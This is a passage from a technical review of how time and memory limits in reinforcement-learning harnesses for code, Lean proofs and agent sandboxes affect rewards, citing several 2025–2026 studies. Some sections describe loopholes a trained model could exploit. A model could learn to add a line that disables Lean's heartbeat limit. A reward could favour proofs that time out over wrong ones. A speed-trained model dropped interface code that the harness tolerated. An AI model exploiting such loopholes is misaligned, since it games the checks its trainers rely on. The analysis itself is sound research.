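On the palindrome problem the outcome was reversed. Both models first wrote a program that counted down through the candidates, and both found in a stress test that it took more than 60 seconds on a large input. The model trained on small tests submitted the slow program anyway, and all five of its answers timed out. The paper's commentary attributes this to an exhausted tool budget, but in the transcript the model submitted after using three of its six calls. The model trained on all the tests then worked out the method based on remainders, but only one of its five answers passed, while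 three timed out and one was wrong. These cases can only illustrate the trade-off, because five answers per model on each of two problems are too few to measure it.

The models also solved a different set of problems, even though the solve rate stayed flat. The team mixed the weights of a model trained on small tests with those of a model trained on all the tests, in varying proportions, and extrapolated past both ends. The resulting models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every setting, 28.5% at none and 47.2% at only some. Extrapolating past the model trained on all the tests reduced timeouts further and made correct programs 1.14 times as fast on average, over 141 problems that both versions solved. It also produced more wrong answers, and at extreme settings the model increasingly ran out of tokens before finishing.

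### Partial credit and information about failures

Partial credit might help when slow and wrong programs get the same score. Zheng and colleagues tried a reward that rises in steps of one sixth. A program that passes all tests up to 100 characters gets 1/6, one that passes all tests up to 1,000 characters gets 2/6, and so on up to 1 for passing everything. Under this reward, a correct but slow program usually earns more than one that fails on small inputs.

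The trained model ended up on the same trade-off as before, with no better solve rate. A continuous version of the reward did slightly worse. The paper explains this by noting that the stepped reward is exactly the average of the six original ones:

R_shape = (R_2 + R_3 + R_4 + R_5 + R_6 + R_all) / 6

Under the KL objective from the first section, a reward R multiplies an answer's weight by exp(R/β). Averaging the six rewards therefore gives each answer the geometric mean of its weights under the separate rewards. This is a compromise between the six models and adds no new information about why a program failed. The team trained without a KL penalty, so this is an intuition about the result rather than a proof.

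Telling the model what went wrong helped a little more. In another experiment, the harness followed each failed rollout with a new prompt containing the failed program and a summary of its test results that separated timeouts from wrong answers. A control run got the same number of extra attempts without that information. The 32B reasoning model solved 62.6% of problems on the whole benchmark with the information and 61.2% without it. On hard problems, the results were nearly the same, at 30.9% and 30.8%. The model did get better at repairing programs, fixing 17.9% of its failed programs for hard problems on the first attempt, compared with 14.2% for the control.

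### Slow programs that pass

The opposite error occurs when speed is part of the task but the tests are too small to check it. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues call a correct but inefficient program that passes such tests a slow positive. The program that dropped the bars row by row is probably a slow positive.

A slow program that passes earns the same reward as a fast one, so the update reinforces both equally. In the earlier KL example without a limit, slow correct answers were three times as common as fast ones both before and after training. The reward therefore doesn't discourage a model from using the simple methods it started out preferring, and the model will write more slow programs overall as its correctness improves.

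Adding more tests doesn't help if they are all small. Zheng and colleagues compared training on CodeContests with training on CodeContestsPlus. CodeContests has more tests, but they are rarely large enough to make inefficient programs fail. After training on it, 28.9% of the model's answers to hard problems failed by exceeding resource limits, compared with 15.8% after training on CodeContestsPlus.

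*Themis* automatically produces better tests. A language model reads the problem and writes two programs, one that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules and one that generates inputs, including large ones. A reference solution then supplies the expected outputs. Because running every test on every rollout would take too much compute, the system cuts the collection to about a fifth of its size. Language models of different sizes imitate programmers of different skill, and the system keeps tests that expose their mistakes. It also keeps the longest inputs, to catch inefficient programs, and the shortest, to catch errors in boundary cases.

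This design has two weaknesses. The longest input is not always the most demanding, as the palindrome problem shows. The system also discards inputs on which the reference solution takes too long, so a slow reference solution would remove the tests needed to expose other slow programs.

A 7B coding model solved 20.1% of LiveCodeBench after training with the generated tests, compared with 18.7% after training with the original tests of TACO, a collection of contest problems. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from catching slow programs, because Ye and colleagues report no separate rate of slow positives. They attribute the damage done by a weak set of tests to wrong programs that passed. With those tests, rewards quickly approached 1, most groups had nearly equal rewards, and the model learned little.

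### Rewarding speed on purpose

Large tests with a time limit only require a program to finish within the limit. A trainer may want programs to be faster than that, and *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, published in July 2026 by an overlapping team at Meta, makes speed an explicit goal.

The paper compares the speed of programs with that of human solutions to the same problem. Its top-half score is the share of programs that are correct and rank among the fastest 50% of human solutions. Top-30% and top-10% scores work the same way, and a plain correctness score ignores speed.

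Ordinary training on correctness does little to improve these scores. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a 32B version of the open model Qwen 2.5 rose from 49.2% to 54.8% correct, while its top-half score fell from 22.2% to 21.1%. The share of its correct programs that were in the faster half therefore dropped from 45% to 39%.

Rewarding shorter run times barely changed this. With the original tests, a speed bonus raised a 7B model's top-half score from 18.0% to at most 18.9%. Those tests take 0.088 seconds on average, so fixed overheads and small disturbances can outweigh the difference between a good algorithm and a poor one.

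The team therefore built a new data set, DMC-Optim, from the 12,275 problems in CodeContests. It re-ran human solutions on the original tests, then used input generators written by a language model to add 430,215 correctness tests and 352,740 larger speed tests. Removing faulty tests and unsuitable problems left 2,723 problems. Only 1,302 of these had correct human solutions whose run times differed enough to be worth ranking. The team used 1,000 of them for training and 302 for testing.

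The simple bonus still worked poorly with better tests. A model trained on the same new tests without a bonus scored 46.9% for correctness and 20.6% for the top half. With the best version of the bonus, the top-half score rose to 21.7%, but correctness fell to 43.1%. Repeated training runs suggest that differences of less than about two points may be chance, so the loss in correctness is better established than the gain in speed.

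### How time limits enter a speed reward

The most direct alternative to a bonus is a shorter limit. An absolute limit allows the same number of seconds on every speed test. Results for the 7B model show what happens when the clock changes and the collection of tests stays the same:

| Limit per speed test | Correct | Top half | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| 2 s | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
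| 0.5 s | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |

Cutting the time limit from 10 seconds to 2 made little difference, because few programs take between 2 and 10 seconds to run. Fewer than 7% of the human run times on the speed tests exceed one second. At 0.5 seconds, the limit began to separate fast programs from slow ones, and the top-30% score nearly doubled with no loss of correctness. At 0.1 seconds, the set-up failed. The median human run time is 0.099 seconds, so that limit cuts off about half of all human runs.

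An absolute limit doesn't account for some tests needing more work than others. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* therefore also derives limits from human solutions, in two ways. A relative limit is a percentile of the human run times on each test. With the percentile at 30, a program must match the fastest 30% of human runs on that test. What the paper calls a ranked-worst limit uses only the best human solutions overall, and sets the limit for each test to the slowest time among them on that test.

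Under a ranked-worst limit, every chosen human solution passes every test by construction, but under a relative limit, the fastest solution may come from different people on different tests, and there may be no human solution that meets all the limits. DMC-Optim has about 122 speed tests per problem. If a program has an independent 95% chance of meeting the limit on each test, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.95¹²², or about 0.2%. If the harness allows timeouts on up to 10% of the tests, the program's chance of passing rises to about 99%. The paper's limits include an adjustable tolerance of this kind.

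In training, the relative limits did badly at every percentile. After 5,000 steps, models trained with them reached between 31.0% and 35.5% correctness, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two models trained with other speed rewards. The team then stopped the runs because too many groups of rollouts had equal rewards. Ranked-worst limits based on the best 80% of human solutions gave 45.0% correctness and a top-half score of 29.3%. Basing them on the best 20% lowered correctness to 39.2% and the top-half score to 26.6%.

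Tight limits fail because group-based training needs some successes to learn from. After ordinary training, the 7B model's top-10% score is 1.9%. If the harness rewarded only programs that fast, and successes were spread evenly over the problems, 74% of groups of 16 rollouts (0.981¹⁶) would contain no rewarded program. Successes cluster on some problems, so the true share would be higher. Even the speed rewards that the team considered usable left 40% to 50% of groups without a signal at the start of a 7B run.

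For a strong model, the effect can be the opposite. A limit creates a training signal even when every rollout is correct, and here the trainer wants that signal. With CWM, a 32B model from Meta, the best speed reward cut the share of skipped batches by 10%.

Since each training run takes a day or more on many GPUs, the team first tested candidate rewards offline. A simulator applied each reward to human solutions of known speed instead of the model's answers. The team dropped rewards that were nearly always zero or that hardly distinguished good solutions from poor ones.

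### What the full method achieved

The reward that worked best on the 7B model ranks programs by run time instead of setting a tight time limit. The harness lets the program finish, ranks its run time on each speed test against those of the human solutions, and averages the ranks. A program earns the reward if it is correct and its average rank is in the top 30%. One slow test therefore worsens the average rank but does not by itself disqualify the program.

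| Model | Training | Correct | Top half | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | New tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | New tests and ranking | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | New tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | New tests and ranking | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
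| CWM 32B | Original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| CWM 32B | New tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B | New tests and ranking | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

The ranking more than doubled the top-30% score of all three models compared with ordinary training. The paper's claim that the ranking also preserves correctness is true when the comparison is with models trained on the original tests. But compared with models trained on the new tests without a speed reward, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 4.3 points of correctness and the other two lost about a point each.

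How the reward combines speed and correctness matters as much as how it measures speed. When the team added separate amounts for each, a fast but wrong program could still receive some reward, and the 7B model's correctness fell to 35.8%. Rewarding speed alone drove correctness to zero. The two versions that worked well reward speed only if the program is correct. The first gives slow correct programs the same score as wrong ones. The second gives wrong programs −1 and correct ones between 0 and 1, depending on speed. In its simplest form, the second scored 47.6% for correctness and 29.8% for the top half, compared with 46.2% and 31.3% for the first. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

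On LiveCodeBench, which was not part of the training data, the median correct program from the speed-trained CWM model was faster than that from the ordinarily trained one in 82.9% of comparisons. But the speed-trained model solved only 25.8% of hard problems, compared with 29.8% for the other, even though this evaluation did not penalise timeouts. The drop resembles the trade-off in the sweep by Zheng and colleagues, but most of it also appeared in the model trained on the new tests without a speed reward, which solved 26.9%. The benchmark also has so few problems that a four-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty.

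The team had another language model compare the speed-trained model's fastest correct programs with those of the ordinarily trained model to find out what the speed-trained model had learned. The judge could classify 174 pairs. In 47% of them, the speed-trained model won by reading and writing data faster, and in 34% through small savings such as tighter loops. Mathematical shortcuts and refinements of the algorithm accounted for 6% each, and a completely different algorithm for 1%. The judge often failed to identify the faster program, and the pairs it could not classify may include more of the subtle improvements. The speed-trained model lost to the fastest human solutions in 153 of the 227 comparisons that had a clear winner.

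The model also learned to leave out class wrappers and other interface code. This code slows a program slightly, and the training harness accepted programs without it. Some other harnesses need it to call a program, so the team had to run LiveCodeBench through plain input and output instead.

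## Time limits on proof checkers: short proofs, slow proofs and lost rewards

The time needed to check a Lean proof depends on the commands it contains and on the machine that runs them. There are no test inputs that a trainer could make larger or smaller, so a model can avoid timeouts only by writing different proofs. A time limit does not necessarily teach the model to write shorter ones, because short proofs are usually quick to check but some are extremely slow. Two experiments that trained provers under different limits reached results that seem to conflict.

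### What Lean spends its time on

Before checking a proof, Lean loads the libraries the proof imports, usually all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. It then elaborates the proof, working out everything the text leaves implicit. Most of the text consists of tactics, commands that transform the current goal or split it into smaller ones. According to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Lean matches each tactic with results in the library, works out which goals remain and verifies the step. Finally, the kernel, a small core program, checks the complete proof.

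Some tactics make one small change, but others start a search, so a single word in a proof can take Lean seconds or minutes to process. The tactic `simp` keeps rewriting a goal with known facts until none applies. `linarith` looks for a combination of known linear inequalities that yields the goal, and `nlinarith` first multiplies the known inequalities in pairs. `interval_cases` splits a statement about a bounded whole number into one case for each value.

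Loading the library takes a fixed amount of time, but a harness does not have to repeat it for every proof. Milikic and colleagues keep Mathlib loaded and reuse it. Where loading counts towards the limit, it distorts comparisons between limits. If loading took three seconds, a 5-second limit would leave two seconds for the proof and a 15-second limit would leave twelve, so tripling the limit would give the proof six times as long.

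### Short proofs that take longer to check

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a 7B model to shorten Lean proofs, measuring length in tokens such as names and symbols. They tested it on proofs written by another model, Goedel-Prover-V2. The test set had 194 proofs of problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and 75 of problems from PutnamBench, which comes from an American university contest. In each round, the model generated many shorter versions of each proof, and the shortest valid one became the starting point for the next round. Over eight rounds, the average length fell from 334 to 75 tokens on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench.

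Most of the shortened proofs were also faster to check. The speedup was more than 10% for 114 of the 194 on miniF2F and 50 of the 75 on PutnamBench. One original proof gave `nlinarith` 18 facts, and the shorter version gave it six. The tactic multiplies facts in pairs, so this cut the number of products from 171 to 21, and the checking time fell from 5.57 seconds to 1.20.

A few proofs became much slower when shortened. In one problem, each term of a sequence is 1 more than the last, the first 98 terms add up to 137, and the task is to show that the even-numbered terms among them add up to 93. The original proof derives a formula for the terms and uses it to evaluate both sums, which takes Lean 0.91 seconds. The short version uses `simp` to write out the sums term by term, 98 terms in one and 49 in the other, and then `linarith` to prove the result. Lean takes 10.84 seconds to check it.

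In another problem, the task is to show that two positive whole numbers m and n with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 have a sum of at least 72. Both proofs suppose that the sum is smaller, so neither number exceeds 71, and then go through the possible values. The original splits on m first and uses `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers, to discard impossible values before it splits on n. Because m × n = 896, only m = 28 and m = 32 remain, which leaves 2 × 71 = 142 cases. The short version omits that step and goes through all 71 × 71 = 5,041 pairs. It takes 74.63 seconds to check, compared with 4.87 for the original.

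These times exclude library loading. On the same machine, a checker with a 5-second limit would accept both long proofs and reject both short ones. For problems like these, a time limit rewards a model for spelling out intermediate steps and punishes it for using one powerful tactic on the whole problem.

### Counting work instead of seconds

Gu and colleagues then ran the same procedure without retraining the model. This time, the system kept the valid version with the fewest heartbeats, Lean's count of work done, instead of the shortest one.

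| | Original | Selected for length | Selected for heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, miniF2F | 334 | 75 | 96 |
| Average length, PutnamBench | 1,468 | 811 | 904 |
| miniF2F proofs sped up by over 10% | – | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
| miniF2F proofs sped up by over 50% | – | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |

The short but slow proofs disappeared from the miniF2F results, and proofs became 21 tokens longer on average. The average heartbeat count fell from 36,300 to 10,400 on miniF2F and from 221,000 to 111,000 on PutnamBench. The model had learned to propose short proofs, so its proposals already included the faster versions, but selecting for length had excluded them.

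According to the Lean Language Reference's *Timing* page, the heartbeat count is the number of small memory allocations in a thread, and it is meant to make timeouts depend less on the hardware. A busy machine takes longer to do the same work but makes the same number of allocations. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in a 2021 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive that the unit users see is a thousand allocations. Lean's documentation gives the same factor of 1,000 between the internal count and the number in a user's settings, so a limit of 200,000 heartbeats allows 200 million small allocations.

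The heartbeat count misses some work. Code that allocates little memory can run for a long time on few heartbeats, and Lean has a function that lets programmers add to the counter by hand to compensate. Each thread also has its own count. In a later discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a participant warned that the count could be unreliable when part of the work happens on another thread. Gu and colleagues turned off Lean's parallel elaboration before counting. A harness that limits heartbeats still needs a wall-clock time limit for work the count misses.

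A submitted proof can raise its own heartbeat limit by including the line `set_option maxHeartbeats` followed by a number, according to a reply in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) that urges readers not to use it. Setting the number to 0 removes the limit. A model could learn to write this line if its proofs kept running out of heartbeats. For their benchmark, Milikic and colleagues reject proofs that contain certain constructs, such as `sorry`, which leaves a gap in a proof, and `axiom`, which assumes a statement without proof, but their list does not include `set_option`.

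Raising the heartbeat limit within a proof doesn't make the proof less valid, because Lean still checks every step. But the heartbeat limit then no longer controls how much computation checking can use, so the harness has to rely on a wall-clock timeout or reject proofs that raise the limit.

Raising the limit does not always work either. Robert (2025) reported in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases* that a file still failed at 200,000 heartbeats, even though the limit was set to one billion in the file and one million on the command line. The error message began with the failure of the tactic `simp` and mentioned the timeout only afterwards. A harness that recognises only timeouts from its own clock would record such a case as a correctness failure.

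### Four time limits on a 7B prover

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, published in June 2026, a team at the South Korean university KAIST trained the 7B prover STP-Lean with time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof. The model wrote each proof directly, without reasoning in words first, in at most 1,024 tokens. The team used 10,000 problems, with four rollouts for each. The prompts set Lean's heartbeat limit to 0, which disables it, so only the time limit stopped slow proofs.

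The 5-second limit gave the worst results on both miniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. Even fairly simple proofs often exceeded the limit, so too few proofs earned a reward. Small groups make this problem worse. If the model proves a theorem 40% of the time, the chance that all four rollouts in a group earn no reward is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If the limit stops half of the correct proofs, that chance rises to 0.8⁴, or 41%.

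The longer limits did much better. The team judged 15 seconds the best balance, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

The team's explanation is that short limits encourage concise, standard proofs. It hypothesises that a model trained on such proofs generalises better to new problems. It adds that long proofs are slower to check and more likely to contain errors, especially when the model does not reason in words.

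Other results give the hypothesis mixed support. Gu and colleagues found that proof length and heartbeats generally rise together, so a time limit should tend to favour shorter proofs. They also fine-tuned a model on two sets of proofs of the same theorems, one averaging 147 tokens and the other 85. The model trained on the shorter set did about 2% better on miniF2F. But both sets contained a proof of every theorem, whereas a time limit removes a theorem from training when all of the model's proofs of it are too slow. In the KAIST team's main training runs, which used the 15-second limit, average proof length stayed stable, although under the hypothesis we would expect it to fall.

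Chance could also explain why 15 seconds came out ahead of 30. The team measured pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled proofs is correct, and pass@64, the same with 64 samples. These are the results before training and after the full method with the 15-second limit:

| Benchmark and measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, pass@32 | 55.9% ± 0.2 | 57.1% ± 0.8 |
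| miniF2F, pass@64 | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 59.2% ± 0.5 |
| ProofNet, pass@32 | 17.2% ± 0 | 18.6% ± 0.3 |
| ProofNet, pass@64 | 19.1% ± 0.4 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |

Training added at most 2.5 points, which leaves little room for large differences among the three longer limits, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. One way to test the hypothesis would be to keep the 30-second limit and add a small length penalty. If the benefit comes from concise proofs, the penalty should work at least as well as a shorter limit.

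The KAIST reward also scores a timed-out proof slightly higher than one in which Lean finds an error. The harness scores each tactic as well as the whole proof. In a valid proof, every tactic gets 1. In a proof with an error, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. If the check times out, the proof and all its tactics get 0.

Suppose one of four rollouts times out and Lean finds errors in the other three. The whole-proof rewards are all zero. A tactic's advantage is its reward minus the average whole-proof reward, so here it equals the tactic's own reward. The update therefore leaves the timed-out proof alone and makes the tactics in the other three less likely. This gives the model a slight incentive to write proofs that time out when it cannot find a valid one. Milikic and colleagues counter this incentive by subtracting 0.02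 for a timeout, which ranks a timed-out proof below one that Lean rejects.

### 60 seconds against 13 on an 8B prover

In October 2026, Milikic and colleagues reported a comparison of 60-second and 13-second limits per proof. They trained an 8B prover under each limit for one epoch (about 21,800 problems in roughly 170 steps), with the same starting model, data and other settings. They chose 13 seconds because it cuts the time to score a batch from 420 seconds to about 90, the same time it takes their alternative method, which uses learned predictions for unfinished checks.

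| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% ± 0.6 | 72.8% ± 0.3 | – |
| 60-second limit | 62.4% ± 0.6 | 71.3% ± 0.8 | 1,050 s |
| 13-second limit | 59.8% ± 0.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 720 s |

Pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves with a single proof, rose by 8.6 points with the longer limit and by 6.0 with the 13-second limit, about 70% as much. The 2.6-point difference is about 13 of the 488 miniF2F problems in the test.

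Pass@32 fell in both runs, by 1.5 points with the longer limit and 3.1 with the shorter one. The paper links the fall to distribution sharpening, a known effect of GRPO. Training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps a single attempt but reduces the variety across 32. A short limit could add to this loss by withholding reward from every slow method. If a slow method was the only one that worked on some problem, it may become so rare that none of the 32 attempts uses it. The larger fall with the shorter limit is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

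The evaluation allowed all models 180 seconds per proof, far more than the 13-second model had in training. That model scored lower because it produced fewer proofs that Lean could accept within 180 seconds, not merely because the evaluation cut off its slower proofs. The 60-second model also got credit for proofs that take, say, 40 seconds to check, so a user who needs proofs that check within 13 seconds might see a smaller difference between the two models.

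Both runs subtracted 0.02 for a timeout, so the experiment changes two things at once. With a shorter limit, more correct proofs lose their reward and more proofs incur a penalty. The earlier audit found that 3.5% of rollouts timed out at 60 seconds, and on the same proofs the share at 13 seconds could only be higher. It cannot be above about 43%, because 64 parallel processes have 5,760 seconds of working time in 90 seconds, enough for only 443 of the 1,024 checks in a batch to run for the full 13 seconds.

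A separate speed test suggests that 13 seconds is tight for this system. The team checked 10,000 proofs from a public collection, using 64 processes and a 60-second limit, and the run averaged 0.179 seconds of elapsed time per proof. If all the processes were busy throughout, each proof occupied one process for about 11.5 seconds on average. The machine and proofs differed from those used in training, so this is only a rough guide.

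The team trained only one model for each limit, and the ± figures in the table describe repeated evaluations of that model. The best indication of how much results vary between training runs is the team's alternative method, which it trained twice, with results 0.5 points apart on pass@1 and 0.3 points apart on pass@32. The 2.6-point difference in pass@1 is therefore probably real. The 1.6-point difference in pass@32 is less certain, because it comes from three evaluations per model that varied by about a point.

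The comparison also holds the number of training steps fixed, not the computing time. An epoch took about 34 hours with the 13-second limit and 50 hours with the 60-second limit, so the faster set-up could have completed nearly one and a half epochs in 50 hours. The result shows that the model learns less per step under the shorter limit, but not which limit produces the better prover for the same computing time.

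### Comparing the two experiments

The KAIST team found that a 15-second limit worked at least as well as a 30-second one, while the EPFL team found that a 13-second limit was clearly worse than a 60-second one. These results would conflict only if both teams' setups did the same amount of checking per second.

| | STP-Lean at KAIST | 8B prover at EPFL |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | 5, 10, 15 and 30 s | 13 and 60 s |
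| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 30,720 tokens |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Reward | Whole proof and each tactic | Whole proof |
| Score for a timeout | 0 | 0, with a penalty of 0.02 |
| Lean version | 4.9.0-rc1 | 4.15.0 |
| GPUs for training | 4 A6000 | 8 H100 |

Lean runs on ordinary processors, so we can infer little from the GPUs about how fast each team could check proofs. How much checking fits within a time limit depends on the processors, how many checks share them, and whether the limit includes loading Mathlib. A proof that needs 30 seconds on a crowded machine might need only 15 on an idle one with the library already loaded. Simple proofs often exceeded five seconds at KAIST, which suggests that fixed overhead or a slow machine used up part of the limit there. By comparison, the three original proofs from Gu and colleagues timed above took 0.91 to 5.57 seconds, excluding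 library loading.

The Lean versions probably matter less, at least for the verdicts. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs under both versions and got the same verdict for 98.9% of them, but they did not compare speed.

The maximum answer length may explain more. A proof of up to 1,024 tokens can contain only a limited number of slow tactics, so few correct proofs at KAIST may have needed between 15 and 30 seconds. Raising the time limit would then have recovered few rewards, and chance could have determined which run did better. The EPFL model could write up to thirty times as much, so more of its correct proofs may have needed between 13 and 60 seconds.

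The experiments fit a pattern in which results improve as the limit rises, while it still cuts off many correct proofs, and then level off. At KAIST the improvement came between 5 and 10 seconds, while at EPFL results were still improving above 13 seconds. The evidence that a tight limit does harm is fairly good, since the tightest limit gave the worst model in both experiments, but there is only weak evidence that a generous limit does. It rests on small differences in one experiment and on an explanation that nobody has tested separately.

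### Putting a price on slow steps

*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) penalizes time gradually rather than relying on a cutoff alone. The system looks for proofs in Tamarin, a tool that checks whether security protocols, such as those protecting Wi-Fi and mobile networks, have the properties their designers intended. A neural network suggests which proof step to try next, a tree search explores the suggestions, and the network learns from the parts of proofs that the search completes.

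Slow steps are a serious problem here because Tamarin has to solve a system of constraints each time the search tries a step. On two of the largest protocols, trying the candidate steps at a single point in the search took 30 minutes on average and as long as 90.

Each step in a proof receives the reward

R = −(1 + βb + αt + τh)

The 1 is a basic charge that makes shorter proofs better. The term b is a penalty for steps that increase the number of possible next moves. The term t measures the time Δt that Tamarin needs for the step, up to a maximum t_clip:

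t = min(Δt, t_clip) / t_clip

It rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then stays there. The term h is a fixed penalty for a step that exceeds its time limit but finishes when the system retries it with a longer one. The weights α, β and τ set how much each term counts. Steps that finish a branch of the proof receive only the basic penalty.

With invented weights, suppose that each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a step at or above the maximum time subtracts an extra 1, and a step that needs a second attempt subtracts a further 2. A route with three steps, one of them slow, has a total reward of −4, while a route with five quick steps has −5, so the search ranks the first route higher. If the slow step also needs a second attempt, the first route drops to −6 and the search ranks the second higher. In either case, the slow proof is still valid and the network can learn from it.

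This is reward shaping, but not the potential-based kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. The total penalty depends on which steps the proof takes, so a longer proof with quick steps can score higher than a shorter one with a slow step. Here the designers want that change, because slow steps use up time that the search could spend elsewhere.

The second attempt also handles timeouts more carefully than a single cutoff does. A step that timed out only because the machine was busy, or that needs slightly more time, stays available with a penalty. If it fails again, the system excludes it permanently. The search can still miss a correct proof that requires the excluded step.

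Cosler and colleagues tested the system on 16 protocol models. For WPA2, the Wi-Fi security protocol, it proved 73 of 85 properties, compared with 43 for Tamarin's built-in search and 75 for search rules written by experts. On the WPA2 properties that both it and the built-in search proved, its average proof size was 34.8, compared with 903.7 for the built-in search. These results reflect the whole system, including the basic penalty for every step, so they do not show how much the time penalties contributed.

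The penalties were not enough where nearly every step was slow. On SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware components, the system proved 37 of 49 properties, while the built-in search proved 43. A single call to Tamarin could take the full ten minutes that the first limit allowed, and repeated attempts at one point in the search added up to 90 minutes. The system could therefore explore very little, and it proved fewer properties than the built-in search, which follows its highest-ranked step each time.

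## Memory limits and truncated output

A correct answer that finishes well within its time limit can still fail because it uses too much memory or because part of its text never reaches the verifier. These failures are harder to spot than timeouts. An out-of-memory failure may look like any other crash, and Zheng and colleagues found that it can also be labeled as a timeout. A harness that truncates text may not record that it did so.

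### The reserved allocation and the hard ceiling

Sandboxes for coding agents are usually containers, isolated environments that share a machine. The software that runs a container guarantees it a reserved allocation of memory and kills it if its memory use reaches a hard ceiling. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) points out that setting both to the same value leaves no room for even a momentary spike in memory use.

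An out-of-memory kill depends only on a program's peak memory use, unlike a timeout, which depends on the whole run. A program might use 600 MB except for half a second, when it needs 1,100 MB to copy a table. Under a 1,024 MB limit, the system kills it during the copy, and the verifier never gets a result.

Spikes of this kind are usually small and rarely coincide. In the production records of *VenusRL* (2026), a system for training agents, each spike added at most about 100 MiB, and fewer than 0.5% of the sandboxes on a machine spiked at the same time. Most spikes came from agents installing software packages. On a machine with 1,000 sandboxes, a shared reserve of about 500 MiB would cover them, while a separate reserve for each sandbox would take nearly 100 GiB. If memory still runs out, the system moves the affected sandbox to another machine with its memory intact, where it continues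 running.

Harnesses that test single programs tend to be stricter. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) sets separate limits on virtual memory, the stack (256 MB) and the size of any file the program writes (64 MB), and the operating system ends a program that exceeds any of them. Virtual memory includes space that a program has reserved but not used, so this limit can stop a program that needs little actual memory. Deep recursion can exceed the stack limit even when the program uses little memory elsewhere.

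### What a memory ceiling discourages

A standard way to count the edits needed to turn one text into another is to fill in a table with a row for each character of the first text and a column for each character of the second. For two texts of 20,000 characters, the table has 400 million entries and takes 1.6 GB at four bytes each. A program that keeps only two rows at a time needs 160 KB. With a 1 GB memory limit, the two-row program passes and one that stores the full table fails. If the task also requires the edits themselves, they are easy to read off the full table, but saving memory requires a more intricate method that takes about twice as much computation. The limit therefore pushes the model towards code that is harder to get right.

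Parallel test runs have a similar problem. If an agent runs its tests in eight processes of 600 MB each, they need 4.8 GB in total, which exceeds a 4 GB limit. Running them one after another needs only 600 MB but can take eight times as long, which may exceed the time limit instead.

Like a time limit, a memory limit is part of the task in a programming contest, but elsewhere it usually reflects only how much memory the trainer's machines have.

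### Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as compiling software. Version 2.0 recommends an amount of processor capacity and memory for each task. Anthropic at first used those amounts as both the guaranteed minimum and the hard limit. Its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let tasks temporarily exceed their allocations.

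In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic compared six resource settings, from the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. It kept the Claude model, the tasks and the surrounding software the same.

| Ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but success did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that crashed at 1x were going to fail anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by only 1.6 points more, while success rose by almost 4 points. More than half of that gain must have come from attempts that had not crashed at 3x. Anthropic attributes it to approaches that work only with spare resources, such as installing large packages, starting resource-intensive subprocesses or running tests that need a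 lot of memory.

One task, `bn-fit-modify`, requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing the usual Python data-science libraries. This works with generous memory limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other agents write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, an approach that fits within either limit. Tightening the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that make good use of heavy tools to those that write lean code.

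The recommended amounts cover processors as well as memory, so the six points probably reflect both. Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, varying only memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, so a smaller effect is unsurprising.

Anthropic measured trained models and did not train any under the different memory ceilings, so the effect on training is an inference, but the mechanism is the same as for time limits. Suppose six of eight rollouts install the libraries and two write the mathematics by hand. Without a ceiling, five of the six and one of the two succeed, and each success gets a GRPO advantage of +0.58. With a tight ceiling, all six installations fail. The one successful hand-written program then gets +2.65, and the five installations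 that would have succeeded get −0.38. Repeated updates like this could teach a model to avoid standard libraries even on machines with plenty of memory.

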